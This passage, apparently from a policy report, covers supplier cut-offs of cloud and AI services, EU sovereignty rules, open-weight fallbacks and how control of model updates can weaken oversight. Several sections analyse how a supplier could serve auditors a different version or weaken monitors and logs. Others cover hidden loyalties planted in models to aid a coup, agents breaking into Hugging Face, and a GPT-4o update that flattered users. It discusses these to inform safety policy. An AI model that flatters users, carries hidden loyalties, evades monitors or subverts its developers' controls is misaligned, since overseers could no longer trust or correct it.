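In the second case, the European Union put Nayara Energy under sanctions on 18 July 2025. Nayara runs a refinery with about 8% of India's refining capacity, and the Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49.13% of Nayara. Ten days after the sanctions, Nayara said that Microsoft had restricted its access to its own data and tools, and blamed Microsoft's "unilateral interpretation" of the sanctions (S&P Global). Staff also lost Outlook and Teams, and Nayara turned to the Indian company Rediff for communications, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services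 to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff*. Nayara argued that neither Indian nor US law justified the suspension.

Nayara sued in Delhi for breach of contract. The court issued a notice, and Microsoft restored the services two days later, before the hearing (WorldECR (2025)). Nayara says the court disposed of the case in its favour, but because the service was already back, the judges never had to decide whether Microsoft was right about the sanctions. Nayara also had to cut refinery output. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes this to a shortage of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts, so the loss of email was probably a small part of the damage.

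Microsoft made the third cut-off without a government order. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's standard terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. The company opened a review, and on 25 September it disabled certain storage and AI services used by a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Smith (2025), in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, told employees that the company had looked only at its own business records and had not opened the customer's files. He also said the Guardian had sources that Microsoft could not reach, so Microsoft might not have discovered the breach without the newspaper.

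Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians* reported that Unit 8200 had apparently already moved as much as 8,000 terabytes out of the Netherlands, within days of the Guardian's article, and planned to put the data on Amazon's cloud. The restriction may have had unintended effects. In October 2026, The Yeshiva World's *EVIDENCE AT RISK* reported that it was complicating the US prosecution of a man accused of taking part in the 7 October 2023 attacks, who was disputing six recordings used as evidence.

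The case led Lawfare to point out that companies can use kill switches against governments as well as for them. All three customers recovered fairly quickly, partly because other companies sell very similar email and storage services. A customer that loses an AI model can also find another one, but it will behave differently, and switching is usually much harder.

### What allied governments said in June 2026

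Two days after the June order, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said that nobody had done anything wrong, but that it would be wrong to accept the situation without diversifying. "It is never a good idea to have one option," he added, according to Fortune's *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI* (2026). Carney ran Canada's central bank during the 2008 financial crisis, and The Next Web's *Canada’s Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis* reported that he drew a direct parallel with that crisis. The comparison is apt in at least one respect, because institutions that rely on the same few models all start looking for a replacement on the same day if those models are withdrawn.

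European officials were angrier. *AI takes centre stage at G7* (Bertuzzi, 2026) quotes a European Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, who challenged anyone to find "a more trusted partner than Europe". The Commission accepted that powerful models might need restrictions but objected to any that hit allies and adversaries alike. Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, said the episode proved that technological sovereignty "was never abstract".

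The leaders of the G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies, were meeting that week in Évian, France. Several delegations talked to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about a plan to give "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, access to advanced American models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*. The White House replied only that it was keeping communication open with its allies and was still dealing with its security concerns about Anthropic's model.

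At a working lunch, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis proposed a US-led alliance to set rules for AI. *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Canada supported the idea but that nothing binding came of it. The G7 leaders' joint statement promised closer cooperation on AI's risks and opportunities, according to the Danish report *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens* (B.T., 2026). Even if the partner scheme had gone ahead, Washington would still have decided which partners counted as trusted.

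### Is a deliberate cut-off likely?

Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, thinks Europeans misread the order. He calls the order a kneejerk response to a reported jailbreak, made with the only legal tool available. If the White House wanted to coerce its allies, he argues, it could do so without forcing its most profitable companies to turn away customers. Milward had made a similar argument to the British MPs in February, saying there was little case for cutting off an ally that buys so much American technology. The committee's chair replied that the Americans had been "threatening to invade Greenland".

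Reiners is probably right about the motive, since the government lifted the controls within three weeks and seems to have asked nothing of Europe. But a customer that loses its model for three weeks suffers the same harm whether or not anyone intended it. Zach Meyers of CERRE, a Brussels think tank, told ABC News that countries in this position can become "extremely vulnerable" (*AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*, 2026). Similarly, the EU's sanctions on Nayara were aimed at Russia's energy business but left Indian office workers without email.

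Both arguments fit into a simple calculation. The most that a customer should pay each year for a fallback is roughly

(chance of a cut-off in a year) × (cost of a cut-off)

Suppose a three-week outage would cost a hospital group $2 million, and the chance of one is 2% a year. A fallback that prevented the whole loss would be worth up to $40,000 a year. If three quarters of that 2% reflects fear of deliberate coercion, and Reiners is right that this fear is baseless, the fallback's value falls to $10,000. But if the group gives AI ten times as much important work, the value rises to $100,000, even at the lower risk. Reiners's argument is therefore a good reason not to panic, but it does little to justify inaction by an organisation that relies heavily on one model.

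Reiners also concedes that Washington wants its allies' loyalty while keeping the right to use its dominance when convenient, and he urges it to guarantee access. Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital policy official, asked for such a guarantee in Washington in June but did not get one for either models or advanced chips. A guarantee would make a cut-off less likely, but the US government could later withdraw it.

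### Europe's rules and proposals

The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, makes it easier to leave a cloud provider. A provider may require no more than two months' notice and must normally complete the switch within 30 days, or within seven months if 30 days is technically impossible. Providers may charge customers no more than the switch costs them, and from 12 January 2027 they may charge nothing. In November 2025 the Commission proposed loosening some of these duties for custom-made services under older contracts.

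These rules help a customer that is unhappy with its price or service. They help much less in an emergency, because they depend on the provider still operating and being willing to cooperate. The benefits office could leave with its own data, such as its prompts and case files, but the Data Act gives it no right to the supplier's weights.

The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act deals more directly with foreign control. The Commission published it on 3 June 2026, nine days before Lutnick's letter. The Commission estimates that European providers' share of their home cloud market fell from about 29% in 2017 to 15% by 2022. Fortune's *Anthropic shutdown sparks global scramble for sovereign AI* (2026) reports that the act aims to triple the EU's data centre capacity in five to seven years. Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in depth* (2026) describes the four levels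 of assurance that the act would set for cloud services sold to public bodies.

| Level | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| 1 | Infrastructure and customer data stay in the EU |
| 2 | Staff are in the EU too; a foreign-controlled provider takes measures to keep the service running and avoid exposure to foreign sanctions and trade controls |
| 3 | EU ownership and control, with exceptions for approved countries that cannot force providers to disrupt service |
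| 4 | EU ownership and control without exceptions; no foreign control over the design, maintenance or evolution of the software |

Nearly all providers to the public sector would have to meet level 1, and national risk assessments would decide which services need more. An American company would find it hard to meet level 2 in full, because the parent company must obey US law whatever its European subsidiary promises. Only level 4 explicitly covers the update channel. If model weights count as a software component, level 4 would exclude every American model, and perhaps Chinese open-weight models too, since their developers in China decide how the official versions change.

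The act is still a proposal. The European Parliamentary Research Service's briefing *Cloud and AI development act* (2026, updated 18 November) notes that several European groups support it, while others, mostly from outside the EU, consider it discriminatory. Some who want more independence are also disappointed. Open Future's *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026) predicts the act will probably "preserve the status quo", partly because it treats sovereignty as a matter of information security. Public buyers would also have to consider how much a bid contributes to Europe's technology industry, but the proposal suggests giving this at most 15 of 120 points, so a slightly better foreign bid could still win.

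### Three ways out

The table shows what a customer could expect to keep if its supplier suddenly stopped cooperating, whether by choice or under orders.

| Way out | After a day | After a year | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local data centre run by a foreign company | Often nothing; some services can run disconnected for a while | Nothing, unless someone else takes over the site | The same |
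| Licensed copy of a closed model | Everything, if the copy needs no outside connection | The same model, without the supplier's fixes | An old model, if enough chips still work |
| Open-weight model | Everything | The same model, any retraining by the customer, and other developers' new releases | The same, if someone still publishes good models and sells chips |

### A local data centre run by a foreign company

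Milward told the MPs that Microsoft's British infrastructure "is not on wheels". A local data centre can keep working if an undersea cable breaks, and local courts can reach the people and equipment inside it. But the company that manages the accounts can usually close them from anywhere. Microsoft disabled the Israeli unit's services even though the unit's data was in the Netherlands.

So on the first day, a customer may find that the chips in the building still work but that it can't log in to them. Milward mentioned one partial answer, Azure Local, which can run disconnected "over a period of time" for some kinds of work. Before relying on such a service, a customer should find out how long that period is and whether the service covers the AI model as well as ordinary files and programs.

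After a year, the chips and the driver programs that let a computer use them would still be in the country. A government could in theory take over the site and hire its former technicians, but they would have to rebuild the accounts, the management software and the routine for security fixes. They still wouldn't have a closed model's weights unless the supplier had left a usable copy. If the work took most of a year, customers would probably have moved elsewhere by then.

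### A licensed copy of a closed model

If a supplier cuts off a customer, a static copy on the customer's own computers will still work on the first day, as long as it doesn't need to contact the supplier. The US military's copies of Claude were in this position. But a sanctions order or a cancelled licence can make it unlawful to run a model that still works. A defence ministry might keep using the model anyway, but a hospital's lawyers would probably tell the hospital to stop.

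Over a longer period, the customer has to look after things that the supplier used to handle. Chips are the easiest to plan for. Suppose the model needs 16 chips, each with a 5% chance of failing in any year, and the customer can't buy more. The chance that all 16 survive for three years is

0.95^(16 × 3) ≈ 0.09

Four spares raise the chance of still having 16 working chips to about 85%, and six raise it to 97%. Six spares add less than 40% to the hardware bill. However, spares only keep the existing service going. If the hospital wants to double its use of the model in the second year, it needs chips it can't get.

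Old drivers keep working with old hardware, so nothing breaks at first. Problems start when someone finds a security flaw in the driver or the operating system. Independent programmers can fix open-source parts, but usually only the maker can fix closed ones. The customer can reduce the risk by keeping the machines off the internet, although the model then loses web search and other outside tools. The supplier's safeguards also stop improving, so the customer has to rely on its own filters to block new ways of getting around them.

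Staff will be the hardest thing for small organisations to provide. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one qualified person on duty at all times takes about five people working 35 hours each, before allowing for holidays and illness. A large hospital group might manage that, but a county benefits office couldn't justify it for one system that drafts letters.

### An open-weight model

Users of an open-weight model have the same problems with chips, drivers and staff, but they can share the work. Any company may run the same weights, so a small office can rent the model from a local host and move to another if the first closes its account, though it would still have to check that the new host runs the model properly. For most organisations, this choice of hosts is the main advantage over a licensed closed copy, since few of them want to own 16 chips. Much of the software for running such models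 is also open source, and programmers around the world maintain it. Huawei benefited from something similar in 2019, when it lost Google's apps but kept the open-source core of Android.

Customers who choose an open-weight model give up some quality. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated that the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. A lag like this matters much more for defending a network than for summarising disability claims.

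Suppose a customer holds a copy of the best closed model when the supplier stops cooperating. If the gap between closed and open-weight models stays at three months, the best open-weight model will catch up with that copy in about three months and be nine months ahead of it after a year. A licensed copy therefore gives the customer time to change models, but it is a poor choice for permanent use.

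All this depends on someone continuing to publish open-weight models. If every developer of leading open-weight models stopped and the closed models kept advancing, the gap would grow from three months to 15 after a year and 39 after three years. Owners could fine-tune their copies on new documents or for new tasks, but hardly any could afford to train a leading model from scratch. The rest would have to wait for another developer's next version, much as customers of a hosted model do. In the meantime they would still have a working model, and nobody could raise its price or switch it off.

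The next version may well come from China. Reiners worries that Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi, which he considers comparable to American models and much cheaper to run, "may prove irresistible" to Europeans just as they have begun to see Chinese technology as a security risk. A Chinese developer can't remotely disable a downloaded copy, but it chose the training data, and a customer's tests can't completely rule out hidden conditions in the weights. European buyers would also depend on American chip designers for replacement chips, and Viola got no promise about those either.

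Governments can reduce this risk by funding more developers. Earlier in June 2026, Canada announced a plan to help like-minded countries build an alternative to the largest AI companies. The Canadian developer Cohere, which bought Germany's Aleph Alpha this year, is offering governments ownership of their models and local computing. If several countries each funded a developer that published its weights, it would matter much less if one government changed its mind. But a hospital would still have no say in what these developers train.

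### Copies that nobody can recall

An open-weight model can't be cut off because nobody can reach all the copies, and for the same reason nobody can recall a dangerous one. If Anthropic had published the weights of Fable 5 on 9 June, Lutnick's letter three days later could have stopped the company from distributing them further, but it could not have affected the thousands of copies people would probably have downloaded by then. The reported jailbreak seems to have been minor, so being unable to recall the model might have done little harm in that case. But a developer has to decide whether to publish before outsiders have used the model much, when it knows least about the model's faults.

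Developers can publish a corrected version and ask people to install it, but how well that works depends on the fault. Suppose 10,000 organisations run a model that sometimes gets drug doses wrong, and 95% of them install the correction within a month. Only 500 still use the faulty version, and most of the harm stops. Suppose instead that the fault lets users extract working instructions for a cyberattack. Most of the 9,500 organisations that update were never going to attack anyone, and an attacker would keep the old version on purpose, so the same rate of adoption could leave the danger nearly as large as before.

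If open-weight models trail closed ones by three months, as Raschka estimates, then withholding or withdrawing a closed model because of a dangerous ability may delay that ability's spread by only about three months. The delay could be longer for a particular skill, since his figure comes from general benchmarks. Even a short delay is useful if defenders get the model first. Before the June order, Anthropic had given Mythos to organisations in more than 15 countries, including some in the power and water sectors, to scan their own systems for flaws. Later open-weight models can't help anyone exploit any flaws these organisations repaired in that time.

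The case for using open weights to end the dependence is therefore strongest for ordinary work. A benefits office could draft its letters with a small open-weight model, and someone who misused a copy would gain little. A water company that relied on Mythos would face a harder choice. An equally capable open-weight model would end its dependence on Anthropic and the US government, but it would also give anyone who wanted to attack the company a tool that nobody could take away.

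## How could control of updates weaken oversight or help someone seize power?

Regulators, courts and outside researchers who check a hosted model test whichever version its supplier serves, through accounts the supplier can close. A supplier can weaken these checks through ordinary decisions about updates and retirement, sometimes without meaning to. Some of the ways this can happen are observed, meaning they have already occurred, whatever the motive. Some are plausible, meaning suppliers have the means but nobody has documented a case. Others are hypothetical, meaning they would also need circumstances that may never arise.

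### Testing one version and releasing another

On 5 April 2025 Meta released the open-weight model Llama 4 Maverick and advertised its second place on LMArena, a website where people compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one. Nobody could download the ranked version. Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation, as its announcement briefly mentioned. LMArena said Meta should have made this clearer. LMArena also added the public version to the ranking, where it came 32nd.

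In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Shivalika Singh and colleagues counted 27 versions that Meta had tested privately on LMArena before launching Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good, and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average. LMArena measures popularity, but a supplier could pick the best of many safety test results in the same way.

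Tested and released versions have therefore been found to differ, and they can also differ without any selection. OpenAI repeatedly updated GPT-4o under the same name, so testers of the first version could learn little about the one that flattered its users. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let outsiders evaluate early checkpoints, which are saved states of a model still in training. It told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that assessors of its o3 model also received the final launch candidates. Testing those candidates narrows the gap on launch day but doesn't cover later patches.

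Volkswagen deliberately made its diesel cars behave differently under test than on the road. Their software recognised official emissions tests and fully controlled pollution only while a test was running. When it pleaded guilty in the United States in 2017, the company admitted telling regulators and owners that a 2014 software update was a repair, when the update actually made the cars better at distinguishing a test from ordinary driving. The supplier of a hosted model would find this kind of deception easier, since it knows which account sends each request and could give auditors a more cautious version. This is plausible, but nobody has documented an AI developer doing it.

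### When does a change need a new assessment?

A supplier could also plausibly avoid scrutiny by classifying a large change as minor. How easy this would be depends on the wording of the law.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model" (quoted by the law firm Goodwin, 2025). According to the National Law Review, a frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

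The statute does not define "substantially modified". Instead, each large developer must publish a framework that explains how it decides when a model is "substantially modified enough to require disclosures". Outsiders can at least criticise the company's test, and California can seek penalties of up to $1 million if the company breaks its own framework. But a company could write a test that few updates would meet. It could also spread a large change over several small updates, because the law doesn't specify which earlier version to compare with. According to a law firm's article on Mondaq, a developer has to report only when it makes the model available to a third party. Large developers must separately send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of models.

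Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system, such as one that helps decide who gets public benefits, must repeat its assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider did not plan for in its first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. If the system keeps learning after sale, changes that the provider "pre-determined" at the start don't count, so a provider that describes its future changes broadly will trigger the duty less often. The act also exempts most high-risk systems that were on the market before its rules for them begin, until they undergo "significant changes in their designs", so their makers have a reason to call every later change insignificant.

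General-purpose models fall under other provisions. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, further training by the original developer never creates a legally new model, and the developer's existing duties continue. Another company that modifies the model takes on a provider's duties only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a guide, the Commission asks whether the modification used computing power "greater than a third of the training compute of the original model".

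Few modifiers will come close to the threshold of a third of the original training compute. Training compute grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens, so if the developer trained the model on 15 trillion tokens, a modifier would need about 5 trillion more to reach the threshold. A company that fine-tunes the model on 10 million tokens uses less than a millionth of the original compute. Yet Qi and colleagues made GPT-3.5 Turbo comply with most harmful requests by fine-tuning it on only ten examples. The threshold spares thousands of small businesses from paperwork meant for large developers, but it is a poor measure of danger.

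The EU's code of practice, which is voluntary and which Meta refused to sign, sets a better test. Developers of the most capable models must explain why they consider the risks acceptable, and must update that explanation if they have reasonable grounds to think it has been "materially undermined". Further training, new tools or more computing power per answer can all undermine it. If a developer makes such a change deliberately, it must update the explanation before releasing the change. Even a small modification would count if it removed a safeguard.

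However, the developer still makes the judgement. OpenAI expected its April 2025 update to GPT-4o to be subtle, so it would probably have seen no reason to revise its explanation until users complained. An outsider with enough information may reach a different conclusion. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, assessed the models Anthropic had in July 2026. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

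### Losing evidence, access and records

Since August 2025, families have sued OpenAI over deaths they blame partly on GPT-4o. The company removed the model from ChatGPT in February 2026. Nothing suggests that it did so because of the lawsuits, and US courts require parties to keep relevant evidence, which probably includes the model's weights. But an independent expert can no longer test the model by opening an account. To find out how ChatGPT answered one user in a particular week, a court would need the whole system as it was then, including any information it had stored about the user.

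Public testing has already been lost. Destroying a model to escape a lawsuit is only a plausible risk, but companies have destroyed other kinds of evidence. In 2015, Volkswagen employees deleted thousands of documents because they expected to be told to preserve them.

Social networks provide the clearest observed cases of companies ending an auditor's access. In August 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising with the help of volunteers. Facebook cited privacy and its settlement with the FTC, but the FTC publicly rejected that explanation. In August 2024, less than three months before the US presidential election, Facebook's parent company, Meta, closed CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and researchers used to see which posts were spreading. Meta offered a replacement, but fewer people qualified to use it.

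An AI developer could plausibly end a critical auditor's access. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has no authority over Anthropic except what Anthropic can revoke, and that METR is too small and too socially close to the company to be a meaningful check. The point about authority is correct, since no law gives METR a role at Anthropic. But expelling METR after promising it access would be embarrassing. A company could more quietly let a short contract expire, or move the important work to models the contract doesn't cover.

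Someone who controls updates could also plausibly disable logs or monitors. A customer can record its own requests and the answers, but usually only the supplier knows which classifier intervened or which model replied. LiteLLM's attacker deleted the records of the malicious release, and an employee with similar rights could do the same. Suppliers also have good reasons to delete logs. In May 2025 a US judge ordered OpenAI to keep chats it would otherwise have erased, as evidence in a copyright case, and the company objected that this invaded users' privacy. Staff can also weaken a monitor without switching it off, by raising the score at which it sends a conversation for review. They may do this because they have too many false alarms to read, so the change would look like routine maintenance even if it was meant to weaken oversight.

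Auditors increasingly use AI models to read records that are too long for people to review. Suppose an auditor has a hosted model screen a million conversations, of which 200 contain serious misconduct. The model flags 180 of the 200. An update then makes it more lenient, and it flags only 120. The auditor sees a third fewer cases and may conclude that the system under review has improved. Such a change could easily happen by accident. Deliberately weakening an auditor's model remains hypothetical, because the supplier would have to know how the auditor uses it and make it worse at that task without other customers noticing. An auditor can guard against both accidental and deliberate changes by regularly testing the model on conversations in which people have already confirmed misconduct.

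### What may embedded evaluators see and publish?

Outside evaluators used to work mostly from a distance, often testing a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this approach misses dangers that arise earlier, while a company is using an unreleased model internally, and reveals little about the company's own monitoring. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both promised outsiders access similar to an employee's.

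Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), published on the French technology site Clubic, reported that Anthropic could not veto the team's conclusions. The company can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

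A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, the safety lab Apollo Research, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Apollo set out its terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce set out its own in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
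|---|---|---|---|
| Team and period | Six people; Anthropic promised ongoing access | Six people for four months | Staff whom OpenAI approves, for six weeks from early December |
| Access | "Employee-like", with company equipment and internal tools | Selected models, training checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, their raw reasoning and selected internal tests |
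| Limits on publication | No veto; Anthropic may redact non-public information | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request redactions; no published results on models it uses only internally |
| What the evaluator may reveal about the limits | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it | How redactions affect the conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected the conclusions |

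Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. This would discourage the nervous employees who have the most to tell. OpenAI answered that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

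Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. He welcomes the programme because no one forced OpenAI to start it, but concludes it falls short of what chief executive Sam Altman promised in September. On these terms, METR has clearly better access at Anthropic than the assessors have at OpenAI.

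Even so, METR's first results show that better access does not necessarily give the public more evidence. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes worked on *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review. They saw only the company's internal risk report, and Anthropic redacted nothing. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators saw much more, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on much of the evidence, which is still better than having only Anthropic's.

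OpenAI's terms don't let Transluce publish results about models the company uses only internally, even though OpenAI may release such a model to everyone as an update the next month. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full findings, so somebody outside management could act on them. METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers a single large training run, so it wouldn't cover a change OpenAI makes in a different run.

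### Hidden loyalties

Someone who controls a model's training could also use that control to gain power directly. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) make the fullest case for taking this risk seriously in *AI-Enabled Coups*, published by the research group Forethought. They start from the fact that people who seize power have always needed others to cooperate. If enough soldiers refuse to follow orders, or enough officials refuse to keep the ministries running, the attempt fails. AI systems that can do the work of soldiers and officials would remove much of this protection.

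AI could help someone seize power in three ways. A head of state might insist on military systems that openly obey one person. A few people might have exclusive use of models far stronger than anyone else's. Or a model might have a hidden loyalty, serving all its users normally but favouring a particular person or group when it mattered. Control of updates matters most for hidden loyalties, because customers would install the loyal model themselves as an update.

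In the scenario, a few senior people at a leading developer build such a loyalty into a model the company uses for its own research. That model helps train the next one and passes the loyalty on, so the plotters need little help from human researchers. Government departments, armed forces and other companies then adopt the later models as ordinary upgrades. In a crisis, those systems obey the plotters or fail to stop them. The plotters might not need to control the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when everyone else believed the outcome was settled.

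Experiments have shown that models can have hidden behaviours that ordinary tests miss and standard safety training does not reliably remove. But nobody has found a hidden loyalty of this kind in a deployed model, and the scenario as a whole is hypothetical. For it to work, at least five things would have to be true:

- The plotters can shape the training without anyone who objects finding out.
- The loyalty survives later training, including any that customers do themselves.
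- The supplier's, auditors' and customers' tests all miss it.
- Powerful institutions let the model take important actions with little human review.
- Enough copies act at the right moment, and neither people nor other systems stop them.

If each condition had a 30% chance and they were independent, the chance of all five would be 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. At 70% each, it would be about 17%. Nobody knows the real figures, and moderate disagreements about each condition can lead to very different estimates for all five. The conditions also tend to occur together. For example, a company whose models do most of its research has fewer people who might notice a plot, and its customers probably trust those models with more work.

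### Could a few people really do it?

One objection is that developers have many employees, and a plot is hard to hide from them. If 50 people worked closely enough on a model to notice something wrong, and each had an independent 5% chance of noticing and reporting it, the plotters would be caught about 92% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). With only five such people, they would be caught about 23% of the time. The objection is strong for a company where people still read the training data and review each other's changes, but it weakens as they hand this work to AI. That is already happening to some extent. NPR describes METR's November assessment as a report on Anthropic using AI to speed up model development significantly.

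In May 2025, one person got around xAI's review and made an unauthorised edit to Grok's prompt, but the edit was too clumsy to stay hidden. A model that was secretly loyal to a person or group would show no such sign until someone made use of that loyalty.

Rival suppliers are another obstacle. If the US military has as many vendors as Hegseth claimed, a plotter at one of them would control only some of the models it uses. Models from other companies could also check a suspect model's work. This protection depends on the rivals being about equally capable. Davidson and his co-authors worry that a company whose AI speeds up its own research could pull far ahead, and its customers might then drop the weaker models. Rival suppliers also offer less protection if the plotters are in government, since officials can favour a compliant supplier and exclude the others.

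Better ways to detect hidden loyalties in models would help a great deal. Apollo's assessment at OpenAI will examine whether training rewards models for subverting their developers' controls, and whether the company could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. Methods that find a model's own schemes might also find a loyalty that people put there. Statistical monitors can detect that a model has changed, but not whom it favours. If the people trying to seize power run the company, they also influence which models and records the auditors see.

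The risk of detection also makes it hard for plotters to test the behaviour under realistic conditions, even though they would be staking their freedom, and perhaps their lives, on it. The behaviour might fail when they need it, because developers still struggle to make trained traits hold in unfamiliar situations. A model that has learned to deceive everyone else might also deceive the plotters, and their attempt could put a system with its own aims in charge. These risks might deter a careful person, but people who attempt coups often misjudge their chances.

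Customers run checks as well, but even tests like the US military's can't rule out a hidden loyalty, because testers don't know which situation would reveal it. Isolating its models probably protects the military more than testing does. Plotters can't send orders to a copy with no outside connection, and that copy can't coordinate with copies elsewhere, so it would have to work out when to act from the tasks it is given. A civilian agency that uses a hosted model over the internet has neither protection, although its model is also less likely to control weapons.

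A hidden loyalty could be useful for aims much smaller than a coup. A model that helps officials compare bids could slightly favour one company, and one that looks for intruders on a network could ignore a particular intruder. Neither would need much authority or many copies acting together, so only the first three conditions would remain. If each condition has a 30% chance of being met, the chance of success rises from about 0.2% to 2.7%. The plotters would also risk less if they were caught. Each decision would look like an ordinary mistake, so an investigator would have to compare a great many of them to see whom the mistakes helped.

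## Which laws and technical designs could divide the control?

A malicious insider, a careless engineer and a minister who orders a change can all act through the same update channel. Requiring several people to approve each update is a natural safeguard, but each extra approval delays the response to a dangerous model, which may do its damage quickly.

### The case for one updater who can act at once

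O'Brien, Ee and Williams made an early case for central correction in *Deployment Corrections* (2023), arguing that some catastrophic risks may appear only after release, so developers should prepare for them much as security teams prepare for break-ins. A later paper from the same institute, *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), lists the corrections a developer can make: restrict particular users, limit how often they call the model, switch off a feature, forbid a kind of use, or shut the model down.

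In July 2026, agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. In November, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a central system for stopping models in the company's research. The system tracks every research job that requests output from a model, and can halt that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) gives the steps in *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026). Monitoring models check the reasoning and actions of the model in training. If they find a problem, they raise an alarm or send the job's identification number to Control Room. The next time the job requests output, the software that runs the model checks the job's permission and rejects the request. The delay can reach 35 seconds because that software keeps a temporary copy of the permissions.

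OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes wider precautions, from research to public release. During training, models have no internet connection, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has got online, according to the Japanese report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026). The 35-second limit applies to research. OpenAI says its public services have a more centralised design and separate means of taking a model down.

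The harm done before a stop is roughly

rate of harm × (time to notice + time to decide + time to stop)

Requiring a second person to approve stopping a model causes a harmful delay mainly when machines can detect the problem in seconds. Suppose 1,000 agents are attacking a company and each takes one action every five seconds. If a monitor notices at once and stopping them takes 35 seconds, the agents take another 7,000 actions. If a second person needs ten minutes to approve the stop, that total rises to 127,000. By contrast, GPT-4o flattered its users for about five days in April 2025, and ten more minutes would have lengthened that period by about 0.1%.

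It makes sense to let one person stop a model but require several people to change or restart it. If 20 people can each stop it, and each has an independent 1% chance per year of doing so wrongly, the chance of at least one wrongful stop in a year is about 18%. Colleagues could reverse that stop within minutes, whereas a harmful update might stay hidden for months.

Even a short stop can hurt customers, though. If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, research models stop producing output until it works again. This is sensible in a laboratory, where a failure mostly delays engineers. But if a hospital's model had the same design and its halt system worked 99.9% of the time, the model would be unavailable for nearly nine hours a year. An attacker could also take the model down by disabling the halt system.

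### The AI Kill Switch Act

A company may also hesitate to stop a model that earns it money. On 23 July 2026, US Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced H.R. 9917, which would require the largest developers to keep a shutdown capability and would let the government order its use. This description of the bill follows Lieu's draft of 13 July, U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026).

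The bill covers AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power at US cloud prices. A company that runs such a system is covered if it offers the system to others through a hosted service or something similar and, together with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. The bill exempts purely personal, academic and non-commercial uses. As computing gets cheaper, equally capable models will fall below the $100 million line, but the Department of Homeland Security would have to update the definitions every year and could correct for this.

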